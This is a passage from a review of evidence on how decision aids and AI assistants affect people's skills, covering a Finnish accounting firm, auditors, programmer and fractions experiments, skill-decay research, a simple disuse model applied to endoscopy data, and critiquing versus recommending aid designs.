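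Pilots also get faster feedback and more regular practice than most users of recommending aids. A pilot who drifts off the glide slope sees the needle move within seconds, and the pilots in the 2014 German study had four simulator sessions a year. A clinician or analyst who accepts a wrong answer may not learn of it for months, if ever.

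## What happened to analysts and office professionals whose software gave the answers?

Accounting and auditing are much closer to intelligence analysis than flying is. Accountants and auditors gather records, decide what the records mean and write a conclusion that they may have to defend months later. A Finnish accounting firm learned how much its staff had come to depend on software when it stopped using a program that had done one of the firm's harder tasks for years.

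### The firm that went back to Excel

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm of nearly 1,000 employees, part of which keeps the books of other companies. One of its tasks was fixed asset accounting, which means recording how buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. This is difficult in Finland because a company's accounts and its tax return follow different rules. If a client buys a machine for €100,000 and in the first year writes off €10,000 in its accounts but €25,000 on its tax return, an accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and keep track of it every year. Otherwise the two sets of figures become very hard to reconcile. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the task mostly by doing it. A director of the national accounting association told the researchers that every accountant should,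 in principle, be able to do it.

In 2008 the firm introduced a specialised program. Accountants entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method, and the program did the calculations and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, and the program's output was formally only a recommendation, but they submitted what it produced. One accountant, whom the researchers call Mary, copied its text into her replies to the tax office. Another, Amy, often tuned out during internal training because the rules were already built into the program. The program also offered explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them.

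In 2015 the firm's managers wanted a single standard platform and replaced its fixed-asset program with a general accounting system that had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants had to do the work in Excel. They did not know that the old program had been recording depreciation differences, so nobody recorded them. Eventually the tax agency and clients asked why the balance sheets did not match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures at all. The firm had to call in consultants from the company that sold the old program, who traced the missing amounts and corrected the reports.

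The accountants had therefore forgotten both how to do the calculation and that one of its steps existed. They also could not explain where the results came from. When the head of the unit asked one of them about some numbers in a tax report, the accountant replied that the numbers came from the program's report. An earlier article on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), adds that the accountants could not tell the managers which features the new system needed. One accountant said the people planning the change had left out the crucial function because they thought it was a "luxury feature".

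Recovery took about two years. The accountants studied the tax rules and the old program's manual, and worked backwards from its stored reports to find out how it had calculated its figures. They solved example cases together and wrote manuals for future staff. The firm sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time attendance was compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving, and Mary said she understood the whole process better. The managers then automated some of the repetitive steps again but expected the accountants to understand them.

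The firm was lucky to still have the old program's records to learn from, access to the seller's consultants, and a unit head who was highly proficient in fixed asset accounting. An organisation with none of these would probably have needed longer.

### How much of it was lost skill?

According to the 2018 article, only three employees had used both the old and the new system. One of them, Sue, had done fixed asset accounting by hand before the program arrived and later felt unsure how to do it, which is deskilling. Amy had not done it before, so for the most part she had never acquired the skill, although according to the 2023 article she had experience with standard cases. The third was their manager. The firm had also made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules, and it lost knowledge when that person left soon after the managers dropped the program, even though nobody's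 skill had faded.

Some of the trouble after 2015 would probably have happened anyway. The accountants' reports often contained errors before the program arrived, so errors in handmade reports are not by themselves a sign of decline. The accountants also had much more work to do by hand.

The evidence comes almost entirely from 25 interviews with 16 people, two of whom worked for the company that sold the program. Nobody tested the accountants before or after. The two articles also differ on basic facts. The earlier one reports more than a decade of use and the later one seven years, and accounts of how long the missing entries went unnoticed range from some months to two years. The missing entries are the strongest evidence because they do not depend on people's memories of how skilled they used to be.

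One firm lost the ability to do a task it was legally responsible for, and nobody noticed for years because the results were good. This single case shows that such a loss is possible, but not how common it is. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found it by chance while studying automation more generally, and they point out that few organisations would willingly let researchers see such a failure. They suggested comparing similar firms that had all used the same program, some of which had since dropped it. If an accountant at each firm worked through the same old client file by hand, the comparison would also show how much skill people had lost.

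### Audit software that does more or less of the thinking

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its business. Early in the audit, they need to work out what could go wrong, such as a big customer that might not pay or stock that nobody will buy. Large audit firms have software that guides this work, and some systems leave much more to the auditor than others.

In 1998 Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance to explain when intelligent decision aids, programs that help people make complex judgements, take over from their users. As Rinta-Kahila and colleagues summarise it, people come to rely on an aid when the task is complex, they know the system well and it suits the way they think. The aid then does the detailed work through which people build and maintain expertise, so even very experienced auditors may lose theirs. Arnold and Sutton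 also predicted that the longer and more widely a profession uses such aids, the less its knowledge will grow, presumably because fewer people work through hard cases from scratch and find better ways of handling them.

In *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) tested part of the theory at three major international audit firms. They asked auditors who had long used their firm's system to list, without it, the main business risks for clients in an industry they knew well. Auditors whose usual system gave less decision support listed more of the relevant risks.

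This is a good test of generative skill because the auditors worked from memory, and it is inexpensive to run. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on interviews partly because, they argue, researchers cannot observe cognitive skills directly. Asking people to do part of the job without the software comes fairly close, though.

The study's weak point is its comparison of only three firms, whose auditors may have differed because of whom each firm hired, how it trained them or which clients it served. A firm that valued independent judgement might both train its auditors better and choose less restrictive software. Dowling and colleagues also tested the auditors at only one point in their careers, so the difference could mean that some had forgotten risks they once knew or had never learned them. They called the study exploratory and its evidence preliminary.

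Other results are mixed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research by Axelsen in which long-term use of decision aids reduced auditors' procedural knowledge (how to carry out a task), whereas Dowling had tested what auditors knew. They also cite Sayed, who found no deskilling among employees using enterprise resource planning systems, which combine a company's accounts, orders and other records. Orellana found that employees knew less about the task, but that their greater knowledge of the software made up for the loss. That may be true on a normal working day, but the Finnish accountants knew their software well and this did not help them once the software was gone.

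*Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* reports that large accounting firms have increasingly adopted restrictive systems. It also describes a redesigned system whose novice users developed more expert-like knowledge.

### Programmers learning a new library

Recent experiments with AI assistants measure skill much more carefully than the accounting research, but over a much shorter time. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used the Python language at least once a week. None had used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. All of them then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading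 code and understanding concepts.

The gap between the groups' scores, the 50% and 67% mentioned earlier, is 0.74 times the typical spread of scores. Researchers call this ratio the effect size and usually consider anything above 0.8 large. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than the 17 that Shen and Tamkin report. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all of its members finished both programs and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

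Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted that in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
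| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the top half of the table averaged about 33%. The twelve in the bottom half averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people who had no AI. But people chose their own way of working, and those who understood programming better may have been the ones who asked about concepts. The people who had the assistant check or fix their code, which is a little like using a critiquing aid, scored lowest. There were only four of them, and they mostly used the assistant to remove errors without trying to understand them.

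The library, Trio, was new to everyone, so the experiment measured failure to learn a skill, not the loss of one. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, described the participants as mostly junior, but by the article's figures more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The people without AI did better at every level of experience. Missing skills are therefore a risk for experienced staff too, since they also have to learn new tools and subjects. A veteran analyst who moves to an unfamiliar region is in a similar position.

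Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that the results may not predict how skilled people become in the long run. Participants also received a flat $150 and instructions to finish the task as fast as possible, which gave them a strong reason to let the assistant do the work, although they knew a quiz would follow. However, Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with newer tools that write code without being asked a series of questions, because thinking about what to ask may itself help people learn.

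### Fractions and reading after ten minutes of help

In three online randomised trials, Liu and colleagues tested skills that most adults already have. In each trial, some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the correct solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get one. Then they removed the model without warning and set three more problems. A control group did all the problems without AI. Participants could skip problems, which the researchers treated as a sign of giving up.

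| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Effect size | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | −0.42 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.19 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw, which the researchers recognised. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass that test without knowing any fractions. This removed 41 of 163 people from the control group (25%) but only 6 of 191 from the AI group (3%), so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment based exclusions on a pretest taken without AI. The effect fell by more than half, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The second experiment's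 −0.19 is therefore the best estimate for fractions. The reading experiment also used a pretest, but the pretest had only one question and the experiment had far fewer participants.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 89% for the few who had not used the assistant. The researchers say that this pattern is not necessarily causal. People who ignored the assistant did much better than the control group (77%), which never had one, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Those who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated, and the three easy pretest questions were too few to rule this out.

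People do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. The control group had just solved eleven or twelve similar problems alone and saw the correct solution after each mistake, so they had warmed up and possibly relearned something from school. Many people in the AI group had practiced much less. The AI group may also have resented losing the assistant. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that unaided work feels harder than before. Under all of these explanations, people could still have the skill but be slower or less willing to use it. The experiments ended after about fifteen minutes, so they do not show whether the effect lasts.

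Researchers who test people online also have difficulty keeping the control group from using AI. In an early pilot study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. They moved to another platform and used screen recordings to check compliance. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help. If some people in their control group had a chatbot open throughout, the group's good results at the end would be partly due to the chatbot.

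### Students who learned more with AI

A third experiment suggests the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about and write an essay on blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. Only some could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 6.3 percentage points higher than the rest, an effect size of 0.25. A week later the effect size was 0.27.

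The students had different incentives from the programmers. Each correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes, which gave them a reason to learn the subject, and most of those with ChatGPT used it to learn. While 44% had it explain difficult concepts, only 16% had it draft text. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares these experiments, notes that students who had ChatGPT generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. Students in the AI group also broke the rules more often during the test, which may have raised their scores a little.

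The three experiments are fairly consistent with each other if people learn with an assistant when they have a reason to and otherwise let it do the work. Most office workers are in a position more like the programmers' than the students'. The Finnish accountants had a legal reason to understand their reports, but the firm rewarded them for finishing the work, and they remembered the legal reason only after the program was gone.

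It is less clear whether the harm lasts. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes an experiment in which learners who could get AI help whenever they wanted did worse, and the gap remained weeks after the training ended. This too was a failure to learn, among people practising a game. None of these experiments gave skilled professionals an aid for months and then tested them without it.

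### Six months of questionnaires

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) covers a long enough period to help fill that gap, but it does not do so. It surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Reported accuracy fell from 95.2% to 47.8%, but this does not establish a loss of skill.

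Performance fell from the easiest problem to the hardest, as one would expect, not from the start of the study to the end. Each survey included four mathematical problems, ranging from a simple percentage to a linear optimisation. Participants could use ChatGPT, so their answers do not measure unaided performance. The number of respondents also seems to have varied, since the first three percentages match 21 people and the last matches 23. Almost all the other data are self-reported, such as how confident participants were that they could prove an answer correct. There was no comparison group, and participants joined and left between surveys. The results give some evidence of how quickly people adopted ChatGPT and how hard they found it to check its answers, but they do not show whether anyone lost a skill.

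None of the people in these studies was an intelligence or imagery analyst. The auditors are the closest comparison, since listing what might be wrong with a company resembles listing what might explain a set of reports. An intelligence agency could adapt Dowling's test by asking analysts who use different software to list, without it, the plausible explanations for a familiar kind of evidence. It could repeat the test every year with the same people. An intelligence agency would need such a test more than the Finnish firm did, because the accountants' clients and the tax agency had their own figures and complained when the numbers didn't match, while someone who reads an intelligence assessment often has nothing to compare it with.

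## Why might accepting recommendations wear a skill away?

The auditors who listed fewer risks, the accountants who couldn't rebuild a calculation and the endoscopists who found fewer adenomas may have done badly for different reasons. People may lose an ability through disuse, because they stop practising the steps that the software does for them. They may instead keep the ability but look less carefully because help is usually there. Van de Sande and colleagues favour reallocation, in which people move their attention to other parts of the job. These explanations make different predictions, so researchers can in principle tell them apart.

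| | Disuse | Reduced effort | Reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The ability itself | The care people take | Where people direct their attention |
| How unaided performance falls | Slowly, over months or years | Fast, perhaps within minutes | As fast as working habits change |
| How it recovers | With practice | Fast, once people try harder | When people turn back to the neglected step |
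| Other measures of the job | No reason to improve | No reason to improve | At least one should improve |
| Effect of a bonus or reminder | Little | Large and immediate | Large, at some cost elsewhere |

### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists have studied disuse for more than a century, and at first they often tested themselves. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes two who did this with typing. Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then practised again for 11 days. Hill returned to typing after 25 years without practice, and again 50 years after learning, when he was over 80. In these early studies people usually started below their old level but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

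In 1998 Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel reports that they found practically no loss of skill within a day of training but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more. A loss that large would put an average trainee at about the 8th percentile of the group's end-of-training scores. But half of the results came from breaks of a week or less, and only 2% from breaks of more than a year.

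Tatel repeated the analysis with far more studies, restricting it to skills that involve movement. The resulting journal article, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), gives an average loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pooled 111 results from workplace-style training, also found a moderate loss overall, but no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break.

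Most people in these studies had trained briefly and then stopped. A clinician with a recommending aid has usually trained for years and still does part of the task, so the loss should be slower, although experience may protect people less than one would expect. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of mostly military and aviation research, quotes Prophet's 1976 conclusion that the amount people forget depends much more on the length of the break than on how skilled they were. On that view, an expert still performs better than a novice after a year away, but only because the expert started higher. But in a simulated space mission described in the same review, people who had practised 60 times lost twice as much as people who had practised 120 times.

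Researchers also disagree about which skills fade fastest. In an experiment Gawron describes, people's continuous control of a space vehicle held up fairly well for three months, but their memory for procedures was much worse after one month. Arthur and colleagues likewise found that people lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones. Yet Tatel found that people retained complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because learning them takes more attention. The complex tasks were also more often real-world tasks, so it is hard to tell which feature mattered. Tatel excluded tasks with a purely verbal answer, such as listing possible diagnoses, so the monthly rates above may not apply to the skills that recommending aids are most likely to replace.

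The evidence on recovery is more encouraging. A 1972 review that Gawron cites found that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the practice trials they had first needed. In another study, commercial pilots who had lost proficiency regained it with 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air. Someone whose skill has faded through disuse may therefore recover it with little practice, but is still at a disadvantage in the first few attempts, which may be the ones that matter in an emergency.

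Occasional practice seems to slow the loss, though the evidence is weaker than the main result suggests. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy fell by about 0.02 standard deviations a month among people who had some chance to use the skill during the break, compared with 0.08 among the rest. But in the same model, people with some practice start about 0.6 standard deviations lower, so their accuracy is higher than the others' only after about ten months. The studies with and without practice probably differed in other ways too.

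### Reading an answer is weaker practice than producing one

Research on memory suggests that approving twenty treatment plans a day may not be enough to maintain a clinician's skill at planning treatment. People remember an answer better if they produced it themselves than if somebody showed it to them, which is known as the generation effect. Typical experiments ask some people to solve an anagram, complete a sentence or fill in the missing letters of a word such as "ALC-H-L", while others read the answer. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. According to *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning*, the advantage grows with the time between learning and testing.

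*Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* summarises a more recent meta-analysis by McCurdy and colleagues, in which the advantage of producing answers over reading them was about twice as large when the same people did both (0.144) as when separate groups did each (0.073). One explanation is that people who do both attend more to the items they must produce and neglect those they only read. Separate groups are the better comparison for a doctor who always accepts recommendations and a colleague who never sees any, so the larger figure probably overstates the difference between them. A clinician who alternates between aided and unaided cases is more like the people who did both, and so may learn unusually little from the aided cases.

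It is also unclear how far the effect extends to difficult work. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects* reports that it was larger for simple tasks, such as easy sums, while McCurdy and colleagues found that difficulty made no difference. When people learn from connected text instead of single words, the results depend on the test. *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* cites a meta-analysis in which people who had generated part of the text did better at free recall (an effect size of 0.60), but not on tasks such as multiple-choice questions.

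A multiple-choice test for deskilling could miss a weakness in recalling the options unprompted, which is the core of generative skill. Experiments on the generation effect measure whether people remember a particular answer, but a doctor rarely sees the same problem twice in exactly the same form and has to apply the underlying knowledge to a new one. The effect makes it plausible that approving answers is poor practice for diagnosis, but it doesn't show how much diagnostic ability a doctor would lose by doing it.

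### Looking less carefully

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI reduces endoscopists' effort, leaving them less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite the eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled less with the software on, and a mammography experiment in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support.

It is sensible to save some effort while an accurate aid is running. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, cite research showing that, under a heavy workload, automation starts to improve people's results once it is right about 70% of the time. People also have social reasons to stop thinking for themselves, because agreeing with the aid may look safer. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction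 to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker imagines an expert who overrules the software, turns out to be wrong and has to defend the decision.

These motives for making less effort disappear when the software is off. Macnamara and colleagues say complacency should end once the automation is gone, because it is a response to having help available. The Polish endoscopists could see whether the software was marking polyps, so on days without it they had no reason to expect help. Reduced effort can explain their lower detection on those days only if the habit of looking less carefully carried over.

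A habit formed while using AI could plausibly carry over into unaided work, since participants in Liu's trials did worse without AI after only about ten minutes of help. Casner's pilots are weaker evidence because, although their minds wandered more with the autopilot on, their thoughts returned to the flight when they had to fly by hand. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists were near their old detection rate once they no longer had the software, which is consistent with either a habit that fades quickly or no effect at all.

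A direct test of whether people have lost a skill would be to ask them to try harder. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, replying to letters about their study, mention prompts that force people to think before they decide, which might restore their critical thinking. If endoscopists returned to their old detection rate on the first day with such a prompt, they could not have lost the ability. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the prompt might not have worked.

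### Attention that moves elsewhere

van de Sande and colleagues write that the Polish study shows skill reallocation already happening, and compare it with what calculators and autopilots did to earlier skills. This overstates the evidence. Reallocation requires that people get better at something else, or at least spend more time on it, and the Polish data contain no clear sign of either.

Van de Sande and colleagues hope, among other benefits, that endoscopists will expose more of the bowel lining. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure that, but they recorded whether the endoscopist reached the far end of the large bowel. The share of incomplete examinations was 0.5% before the software arrived and 1.2% on unaided days afterwards. Only twelve examinations were incomplete in all, so the rise means little, but the figures show no improvement.

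The other hoped-for benefit is better judgement about which lesions matter. Among patients with at least one detected adenoma, the average number of advanced adenomas rose from 0.22 to 0.28. Endoscopists who concentrated on serious lesions and passed over tiny ones would produce this pattern. But the rise could easily be due to chance (p=0.26), and less careful endoscopists would also miss the small, inconspicuous adenomas first.

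Reallocation is a more plausible explanation in jobs where people clearly take on new work. The radiotherapy hospital treated more patients once planning became faster, and employees in one of the accounting studies knew less about the task but more about the software. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often people will need the neglected skill. Disuse can also accompany reallocation. An endoscopist who stops searching each frame because the software does it will, over the years, get less practice at searching. People may be able to reverse the change overnight at first, but later need practice to recover the skill.

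### Why people may not notice their own decline

Macnamara and colleagues argue that experts who use AI may not notice that their skills are fading. A surgeon who has not operated for two years knows they are out of practice, but one who operates successfully every week with an AI assistant may conclude that nothing has changed, even if the software now identifies the anatomical landmarks. Identifying landmarks is a mental part of the task, so the surgeon can easily miss that they have stopped practising it.

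Learners may also develop an illusion of exploratory breadth, believing they have considered every possibility when they have considered only those the AI offered. Macnamara and colleagues draw this idea from work by Messeri and Crockett. A trainee who reads a list of five diagnoses can examine each one carefully and feel thorough, without discovering that they would not have thought of a sixth.

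Macnamara and colleagues' paper is a theoretical argument and reports no original data. Some support comes from a 1973 study of private and commercial pilots, described in Gawron's review, in which the pilots' assessments of their own skill were unrelated to their performance in three test flights. The airline pilots Gillen studied had also expected to manage manoeuvres that many of them then flew poorly. But people do sometimes notice their skills slipping. Several of the radiotherapy planners did, perhaps because they still planned some cases by hand and could feel the difference, a comparison that someone who always works with the aid cannot make.

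### A simple model of disuse

A small calculation shows what disuse alone might do. The model is an illustration, and no study has tested it. Suppose that skill is 1 at the start, and that each month it changes as follows:

Sₙ₊₁ = 0.95 Sₙ + 0.05 u

Here Sₙ is skill after n months and u is the share of cases the person does unaided. If someone does every case unaided (u = 1), their skill stays at 1. Someone who does none unaided loses 5% of their remaining skill each month and has half their original skill after about 13.5 months, close to the 13 months that *Procedural skill retention and decay* gives for speed. The model assumes that aided cases give no practice.

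If 40% of cases are unaided, skill falls from 1 to 0.95 + 0.02 = 0.97 in the first month, then to 0.94 and 0.91 in the next two months. After n months it is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95ⁿ, or 0.72 after a year. An organisation that tested its staff after three months would see a loss of about 9%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary, temporary dip in performance.

In Poland, the endoscopists used the software in 53% of colonoscopies after it was installed, so u, the share done without it, is 0.47. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or 79% of its starting level. The model's 5% monthly loss would have lowered the rate by only about two percentage points in three months. Under several assumptions, matching the observed drop would take a loss of about 16% a month.

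| Assumption | Monthly loss needed |
|---|---|
| Detection had fallen by 6.0 points at the end of three months | 16% |
| It had fallen by only 1.6 points, the small end of the confidence interval | 4% |
| It had fallen by 10.5 points, the large end | 33% |
| The 22.4% is an average over the three months, not the final level | 31% |
| Aided cases give half as much practice as unaided ones | 41% |
| An endoscopist with no skill left would still find adenomas in 10% of patients | 27% |

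A rate of 16% a month is not unheard of. Gawron cites a study of 200 soldiers who lost 18% to 26% of their skills in the six weeks after basic training, or 12% to 18% a month. But those soldiers had only just learned their skills, while the Polish endoscopists had decades of experience. Most of the more realistic assumptions also make the required loss larger. The study did report an average, though it left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, which lowers the 31% somewhat. An endoscopist also surely gets some practice from an aided examination.

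The result is worse for disuse if skill depends on how many unaided cases a person does, whatever the share. The endoscopists did about 82% as many unaided colonoscopies in the later period as in the earlier one. In that version of the model, skill can never fall below 0.82, however fast it fades, and so disuse alone cannot produce a fall to 0.79. (The earlier count may be too low, because the centres seem to have stopped at about 200 patients each.)

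Lost ability is therefore unlikely to explain most of the decline in Poland, although it could if the true decline was near the small end of the confidence interval. Reduced effort, a different mix of patients and the heavier workload that winter are all more likely explanations.

The model has serious limits. Detection rate does not change in proportion to skill. A slightly less attentive endoscopist might miss many tiny adenomas and so lose several points, and the Polish figure would then overstate the loss of skill. The model also assumes that relearning is no faster than forgetting. A person who had fallen to 0.72 after a year would need nearly three years of fully unaided work to get back to 0.95, which contradicts the evidence that people relearn quickly. Finally, the model implies that someone who does 40% of cases unaided will eventually keep only 40% of the skill, although a few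 unaided cases a week may be enough to maintain most of it.

The timing of the fall would indicate its cause better than the size would. Disuse should produce a gradual decline in unaided detection, while reduced effort should produce a drop soon after the software arrived. A change in patients or workload should appear after 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its screening programme. The Polish researchers could plot their results by date, but the endoscopists did only 50 or 60 unaided colonoscopies a week, so chance would typically move each week's detection rate by five or six percentage points. Telling the three patterns apart would take data from many more centres.

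## Do critiquing designs better preserve the ability to produce an answer?

If skills fade because people stop practising them, software that makes people practise should slow the loss. The argument for critiquing aids has three steps:

1. The person has to produce an answer in every case, so practice continues.
2. The comment concerns a mistake this person has just made, so it teaches something they need to learn.
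3. People who go on practising and learning from their mistakes will still perform well when the aid is off.

Some evidence suggests that practice helps preserve skill, though it doesn't come from professionals. In Volz's flight-planning experiment, students who kept calculating by hand lost less skill than those who switched to a tablet. Without feedback they still got worse, so producing answers may not be enough. Several experiments have tested whether people learn from comments on their own answers, over minutes or days, with mixed results.

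No study appears to have given some people a recommending aid and others a critiquing one, then tested everyone without either aid weeks or months later. de Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most studies of designs that make people reason for themselves last a single session. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, described in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), people judged claims better while they could discuss them with an AI, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell during that time. The study had no comparison group, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall.

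### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest way to turn a recommending aid into something like a critiquing one is to hide its answer until the person has given theirs. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn more this way. Online participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each of eight such facts came up three times, first in a starting question, then in a question with some form of help, and last in a question without help.

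The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different kind of AI help. Every experiment also included feedback without AI. For some facts, participants learned only whether their answer was right, and for others they also got a one-sentence explanation. The table shows the share of the possible improvement that participants made between the starting and final questions, where 0 is no improvement and 1 is a perfect final score.

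| AI help | People | Learning with the AI help | Learning with "right" or "wrong" only | Learning with "right" or "wrong" and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation from the start | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People who answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation gave better final answers, because many of them changed their minds. But they learned no more than they did from being told only whether they were right or wrong, and neither did people who saw the recommendation from the start. This suggests that answering first is not enough to make people learn.

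But the last column also describes a kind of critique. People answered alone, found out whether they were wrong and read an explanation identical to the one the AI gave. They learned about twice as much as people who got no explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback on their answer than to optional advice, or may trust human experts more than an AI. People who saw the AI's recommendation may also have accepted or rejected it without thinking about the explanation.

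People also learned from the feedback that they were wrong, but from the AI only that it disagreed with them. The instructions warned that the AI was not always right, although the researchers had made it always right. A critiquing aid in a clinic or an intelligence agency is usually in the AI's position, because nobody knows the correct answer when the person needs the comment, so it may teach less than feedback known to be correct.

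The experiment is limited as evidence about deskilling. The participants had no special knowledge of nutrition and nothing at stake, and the paid ones finished in a median of six minutes. Eight facts were divided among three conditions, so each person's learning score for a condition was based on two or three questions. The experiment also tested whether people learned new facts, whereas working professionals mainly need to keep an ability they already have. Answering first could preserve that ability even if the AI's comments taught them nothing.

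### Help that stops short of the answer

In the nutrition experiments, the AI help that did teach people was an explanation without a recommendation. They read, for instance, that milk contains a lot of carbohydrate, and had to work out which meal that favoured. They learned as much as people who got expert feedback, and also answered better while they had the help. A replication with 270 more people found the same result. People who enjoy demanding thought learned more from these explanations (0.39) than people who don't (0.26).

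Gajos and Mamykina got the idea from research on navigation. Dey and colleagues had compared two displays that showed people their location on a map, one with arrows marking when to turn and one without. People found their way equally well with both, but learned more about the area without the arrows.

In the best-known test with a language model, a school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a tutor that gave structured help harmed students' later unaided work less than unrestricted AI help did. Liu describes the improvement as only partial. The result does not show that the tutor made students better than they would have been without AI.

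People may also benefit from explaining their own reasoning to an AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with or without an AI's help. Those with help averaged 27 of 64 discs in the assisted round, compared with 22 for those without, but had no reliable advantage when they later played alone. Only the participants who had explained their thinking to the AI most often did significantly better than people who had never had its help. They chose to do this, so they may have been more thoughtful players from the start.

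### Explaining why the person's own choice was wrong

Besides showing a second answer, a critiquing aid can explain why that answer is better than the person's. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with 628 people who had to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, while a contrastive one compared it with resistance training, which builds muscle better but does much less for flexibility.

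Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The AI was right on 71% of the 14 questions, and its mistakes were plausible. The table shows scores on the last five questions, adjusted for how well participants did on the first five.

| What people had during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| AI's answer and the reasons for it | 39% |
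| AI's answer, contrasted with a random alternative | 41% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's answer contrasted with it | 43% |
| AI's answer, contrasted with the choice most people would make | 47% |

Participants who answered first and then learned why the AI disagreed did only slightly better than those who used an ordinary recommending aid. The advantage was four points, or about a fifth of a question on a five-question test. The effect size was 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.40, so the true effect could be a slight disadvantage or a useful benefit. The participants who answered first also did significantly better than those who had no AI, but that comparison does not test whether critiquing is better than recommending.

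The best results came from an aid that was technically a recommending one, because it gave its answer before the person decided, but it also described the mistake the person was likely to make. People learned significantly more from it than from the ordinary recommendation. They also felt more competent and independent than those who had to answer first, although the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. What an aid explains may therefore matter more for learning than whether it gives its answer before or after the person does.

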